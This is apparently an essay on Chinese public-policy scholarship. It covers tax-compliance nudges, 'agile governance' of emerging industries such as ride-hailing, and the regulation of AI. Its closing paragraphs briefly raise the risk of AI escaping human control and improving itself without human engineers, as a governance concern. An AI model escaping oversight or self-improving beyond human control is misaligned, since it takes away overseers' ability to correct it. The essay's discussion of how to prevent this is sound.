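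Transparency and long-run subsidies worked better together than separately, possibly because people put more trust in a promise of money years from now when they can check on the government making it. Openness and responsiveness also mattered more to people exposed to severe policy problems. For clean heating, this suggests that consultation would be worth the time it takes, especially in the most polluted places. But people give up nothing by supporting a hypothetical policy, and they might be less supportive once they had real heating bills to pay.

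A field experiment avoids that difficulty because researchers observe what people actually do. Yang, Zhao and Zhou Hao used one in "Information nudges and tax compliance" (*Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, 2024). An information nudge is a message to taxpayers that doesn't change what they owe or the penalty for not paying.

Such messages usually have small effects. Asatryan and Antinyan (2024), in *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, combined the results of many experiments in which about a quarter of taxpayers complied without a nudge. A simple reminder raised compliance by 2.7 percentage points. Adding an appeal to people's sense of duty raised it by another 1.4 points, while adding a warning about enforcement raised it by another 3.2. A reminder with a warning would therefore bring compliance to about 31 percent. Messages cost little enough for that to be worthwhile, but a better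 letter from the government would not be enough to help a family that cannot afford its heating.

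## Regulating new industries and AI

When an industry is new, the government may not know what it will become, what harm it could do or which existing law applies to it. To address this problem, Xue and Zhao proposed agile governance in *走向敏捷治理* ("Toward Agile Governance"), a 2019 article in Chinese Public Administration. Under this approach, regulators work with the industry to adjust the rules step by step as a technology develops, instead of fixing them in advance.

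Agile governance resembles their model of truncated decision-making, in which the government also acts early and makes corrections later. But the model describes what Chinese officials do, including the drawbacks, while agile governance is a recommendation.

### Why ordinary rules fit new industries badly

Xue and Zhao start from three kinds of uncertainty about an industry: the path it will take, the risks it brings and the market's confidence in it.

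Uncertainty about the path is a problem because regulators usually write rules for a known product sold by a known kind of firm. If the business changes within a year, the rules may cover something that no longer exists and miss whatever replaced it. Uncertainty about risk means the regulator lacks the accident records that normally inform a safety standard. The regulator then has to guess, and could shut down a harmless industry with strict rules or let a dangerous one grow until it is hard to control.

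Market confidence is different because the regulator affects it. Investors and customers watch what the government does, so a sudden ban can drive money out of an otherwise viable industry. Waiting for better evidence also affects confidence, since firms may take the regulator's silence as permission or as a threat.

The article argues that regulators should rethink their legal assumptions, how they assess risk, and how they balance interests. Existing law sorts businesses into categories, such as taxis and private cars, and a new business may fit none of them. A single risk assessment before approval is of little use if most of the evidence becomes available afterwards. As for interests, established firms are organised and have licences to defend, while many people who would benefit from a new industry are not yet its customers.

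CIDEG's undated report *Innovation of industrial organization and regulation on emerging industry* describes the same gap. New industries meet a large demand and fix some long-standing problems in older ones, but suitable regulation has been slow to emerge.

### Where the idea came from

Software engineers have used "agile" since 2001 to describe building a product in short cycles and revising it after each one. The World Economic Forum's 2018 white paper, *Agile Governance*, applied the word to public policy. It defines agile governance as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking", and adds that governments are no longer the only ones who develop policy. Hua, in *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China*, credits the white paper with introducing the concept. Hua also points to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which called for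 an "agile" approach to the international governance of AI.

The Forum's definition is so broad that few people would object to it. Xue and Zhao applied the idea to the regulation of emerging industries and set out how it differs from ordinary regulation in its principles, its tools, and the relationship between regulator and firm. This detail is probably their main addition, and it makes the idea easier for regulators to apply and for critics to dispute.

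The Chinese government has a similar idea, "inclusive and prudent regulation" (包容审慎监管). Under it, officials give new kinds of business time to develop and room to make mistakes, and intervene according to the size of the public risk. Liu Quan (2022), in *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* ("The Rule-of-Law Logic of Inclusive and Prudent Regulation"), points to Article 55 of a national regulation on the business environment, in force since 1 January 2020. The five-year plan adopted in March 2021 repeated the commitment. Officials had been using the phrase since at least 2017, so the publication of Xue and Zhao's article a few months before the regulation took effect is not evidence that the article influenced the text.

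### Ride-hailing in Shanghai

Ride-hailing is a good industry for testing the framework. A teaching case on SPPM's website, *互联网+约租车模式的"合法化"之路* ("The Road to 'Legalising' Internet Ride-Hailing"), describes what happened in Shanghai. Companies such as Didi and Uber used mobile apps to connect passengers with private cars. This put idle cars to use but raised questions about safety, drivers' qualifications, congestion and fair competition with taxis. Many local governments waited, did nothing or tried to ban the service, and the media criticised them heavily.

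Shanghai also treated the service as illegal at first. On 8 October 2015 it gave Didi Kuaidi, as Didi was then called, China's first licence for a ride-hailing platform. In May 2016 Didi and Haibo, a Shanghai taxi company, began a trial of special permits for ride-hailing.

All three of the 2019 article's concerns are visible in this earlier case. The old rules had categories for taxis and private cars, and the licence added one for the platform. Shanghai could learn about the risks by watching a legal service, which is easier than watching a banned one. The trial with Haibo gave at least one established taxi company a share in the new business.

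If a city works out its rules with the leading company, the rules may favour that company over its smaller rivals. The licence shows that Shanghai adapted quickly, but it doesn't show whether passengers were safer or taxi drivers were treated fairly.

Other scholars have applied agile governance outside industry. In *超大城市敏捷治理的路径及其优化研究* (2023) ("Paths to Agile Governance in Megacities"), Gu Limei and Song Yeqin use it to study Shanghai's digital city management system, which is meant to predict problems, respond quickly and resolve them efficiently. They find many agile features, but also difficulty balancing several goals and getting departments to work together.

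### Courts as a source of information

Agile governance needs a steady supply of information about what is going wrong. In a 2024 article with Chen Tianhao and Xu Wei, Zhao considers the courts as one possible source.

Courts are a promising place for regulators to learn about a new industry because disputes often reach them before a regulator has written any rules. A passenger hurt in a ride-hailing car, for example, may sue the driver, the platform and the insurer, and the judge has to decide who is liable under existing law. From a few hundred such cases, a regulator could learn which problems recur and where the law has a gap. Judges also hear from both sides, while a regulator who consults an industry may hear mostly from the companies.

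Court records, however, leave out harms that nobody sues over, such as a small loss spread across millions of users, and they reach the regulator only after somebody has been hurt. They would therefore help more with correcting rules than with anticipating new dangers.

### What Zhao has written about AI

Zhao's only known statements on AI are the two 2024 articles with Xue. She has given no known talk or interview on the subject.

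Xue, Jia and Zhao argue that almost everyone now agrees AI governance should be agile, but that their field has produced little systematic analysis of how to achieve this. They also doubt that regulators are naturally good at agile governance, because a regulatory agency is a hierarchy with fixed duties, which makes it poorly suited to handling uncertainty or resolving tensions between institutions.

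As a remedy, they propose classifying AI industries by risk. They compare how AI businesses develop in different fields and review international experience to derive the main dimensions along which AI risks differ. They then match the resulting classes to a toolbox that covers the full range of policy instruments. A regulator would place an industry in a class based on its characteristics, then choose a combination of the instruments matched to that class. A film recommendation service and a system that reads medical scans would presumably end up in different classes.

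Under the 2019 idea, officials who have to act fast may simply improvise. A toolbox prepared beforehand addresses this important weakness by giving them better options. It also suits bureaucracies better, since agencies are used to sorting cases into categories.

AI is difficult to regulate by industry because the most important systems are used in more than one. China Daily noted in April 2026 that generative AI can produce text, images and code in many settings, so its risks can arise unpredictably across them. The same model may write software for a bank and answer a patient's questions. A regulator could classify each use separately, which would help with bad medical advice but much less with dangers that come from the model's general abilities, such as breaking into computer systems.

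In the other article, Xue and Zhao argue that countries cannot treat AI as just another new technology to govern together. They give three reasons. No country has the practical experience or ability to lead. Domestic problems become global ones more easily than before, and methods of governance built for older technologies clash with newer ones. Companies, researchers and other interested parties already take part in global technology governance, and Xue and Zhao think strategic rivalry between states now complicates it.

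They propose agreeing on principles first, classifying issues so that governments can respond to each with agility, building bodies that connect the parties, and leaving some matters to technical self-governance. Starting with principles makes sense when countries distrust each other, because principles are easier to agree on than inspections, though they are also easier to ignore.

### Xue's account of China's AI rules

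Xue has explained the idea at greater length without Zhao in *Agile Governance*, an interview with Kuo recorded in Dalian, in northeastern China. The Sinica Podcast posted it on 25 June 2026.

Kuo began with the "pacing problem", the lag between what a technology can do and what regulators know how to handle. Xue thinks AI is a special case because new frontier models, which used to appear about every half year, now sometimes come within weeks, and because he cannot think of an area of life that AI will not touch. Ordinary rule-making involves a thorough study, expert review, consultation and due process. If that takes eighteen months and a new generation of models arrives every three months, six generations will have come out by the time the rule is ready.

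Xue's first requirement is a change of mindset, in which regulators accept that they cannot be comprehensive or get everything right, and move quickly anyway. His second is that regulators and companies stop treating each other as enemies. His third is light-touch tools. These closely match the principles, relations and tools of the 2019 article, so the core idea seems to have changed little in seven years, even though the industry in question has changed a great deal.

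China's AI rules fit this description in some ways. Since its 2017 national AI plan, the government has developed the technology and its governance in parallel. It has mostly written separate rules for separate problems, which the interview contrasts with the European Union's comprehensive approach and the patchwork in the United States. In his speech on AI's social application, Xue notes that China has brought AI into its revised Cybersecurity Law, issued regulations on generative AI and on "deep synthesis" (which includes deepfakes), and published standards on ethics and security.

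The generative AI rules of 2023 are probably the clearest example. The government published a draft in April, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and issued the final version in July. The draft said generated content should be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. In the final version, the government asks providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable. It also exempts systems that a developer does not offer to the public. The government called the rules "interim measures", which signals that it expects to revise them.

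It is uncertain whether China will keep working this way. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported in July that the country intends to speed up AI legislation. A broad law could slow the process, or it could set a stable framework in which agencies keep issuing rules quickly.

### Can companies predict what the regulator will do?

Liu supports flexible regulation but warns that it easily becomes uncertain. If officials may decide case by case how much to tolerate, a company cannot know whether something it does today will bring a penalty next year. The 2021 crackdown on China's technology companies makes this a practical concern. Kuo's interview with Xue discusses whether the crackdown was a failure of the agile model or "agility of a different kind". If a sudden crackdown can also count as agile, companies can learn very little from the term about what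 to expect.

In response, Liu proposes keeping the flexibility but subjecting it to legal procedures. He wants the government to let outsiders take part in its decisions, test rules before applying them widely, and supervise the officials who use their discretion. He also wants to protect companies and officials from punishment for honest mistakes, because officials will not allow experiments if they risk blame for every one that fails.

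Two newer tools, the regulatory sandbox and trigger-based regulation, could make intervention easier to predict. In a sandbox, companies try out a product under supervision and within limits. Under trigger-based regulation, the regulator acts only when a specified condition is met. *技术平权视角下适应新业态发展的新型监管方式研究* (2026) ("New Regulatory Methods for New Forms of Business"), by Huang Boping and Qin Xuanzi, notes that China's latest five-year plan names both tools for emerging industries for the first time. Huang and Qin, who study electric and other new-energy vehicles, would use sandboxes for the unknown risks of an early technology and triggers for the remaining risks of a mature one.

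A trigger helps companies only if they know what it is. Similarly, someone must have the legal power to relax the normal rules inside a sandbox. In *静态到敏捷* (2026) ("From Static to Agile"), Lü Yue and colleagues compare AI sandboxes in nine countries and find that practice differs on this legal power and on where the limits lie.

### Who protects the public?

Partnership between regulators and companies leaves out the people who use the technology or have it used on them. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that measures such as the generative AI rules offer the Chinese public little protection. In Zhang's account, they mainly inform and coordinate the industry, including by signalling that the government wants it to grow. This criticism is more serious than saying the rules are too loose, because it means that rules that appear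 to restrain the industry may in fact support it.

One reply is that cooperating with companies is not unusual and is not the same as giving in to them. *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (2025) ("Paternalistic Control, Night-Watchman Care and Partner-Type Regulation"), by Ling Bin and Ma Runyi, finds "partner-type" regulation of AI in both China and Britain, in contrast to a paternalistic European Union and a United States that mostly leaves companies alone. The comparison with Britain is limited, however, because British regulators also answer to an elected parliament, and British newspapers can attack them for being too close to the industry.

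Xue agrees that companies should not be in charge. In a July 2026 interview with People's Daily, translated by Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese policy, he said it was unacceptable for the developers of large models to push society along without giving it a say in the direction. He also said the wealth from AI should not go only to the companies behind it. These are good aims, but in the interview he described no procedure for citizens to challenge a regulator who had been too lenient.

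Zhu Junhua (2026) takes a more open view in *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*. Zhu identifies six groups with a stake in Chinese AI policy, whose interests sometimes align and sometimes conflict. In Zhu's view, trust among these groups will determine whether the agile approach stays immature or becomes a model worth following. But trust can't replace accountability, since regulators and companies may trust each other most when no one else is monitoring them.

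### When a mistake cannot wait for correction

Adjusting rules as problems appear works best when the problems are small at first. It can go wrong, as it did with the rental company Danke, which collected rent from many tenants far in advance, often through loans, while paying landlords in instalments. Danke ran out of money in late 2020. *新兴业态包容性监管的生态变迁与体系创新* ("Ecosystem Transition and System Innovation of Inclusive Regulation for Emerging Industries") studies how the city of Nanjing regulated such firms. Tolerant regulation had helped the business grow, but when a major external shock came, regulatory methods had fallen behind and the agencies involved were not coordinating well enough. Nanjing improved its system only after the collapse.

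A city may not be able to repair the damage from advanced AI the way it can repair much of the damage from a failed rental company. Zhang warns that a lenient approach to AI could let regulation fall so far behind that accidents or even disasters result.

Xue and 24 co-authors published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in *Science* in May 2024, according to Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024). That year he and Wang Jingyu also called for China to invest more in AI safety alongside agile governance, in *人工智能发展的前沿趋势、治理挑战与应对策略* ("Frontier Trends, Governance Challenges and Responses in AI Development").

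In the People's Daily interview, he divided AI risks into misuse, loss of control, and effects on society as a whole. He called loss of control the most worrying and said that preparing in advance was essential. But he also praised China for bringing in laws quickly "when a problem emerges". This fairly describes agile governance and is a reasonable way to deal with deepfakes, but it is not a plan for a system that has already escaped control.

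Xue's best reply is probably to limit where agility applies. Regulators could adjust most rules as they learn and still set a few firm limits beforehand. Xue suggests one such limit himself when he says that humans must keep ultimate control and that developers must avoid a stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers. He does not explain in that interview how a government would know that a company was nearing that stage.
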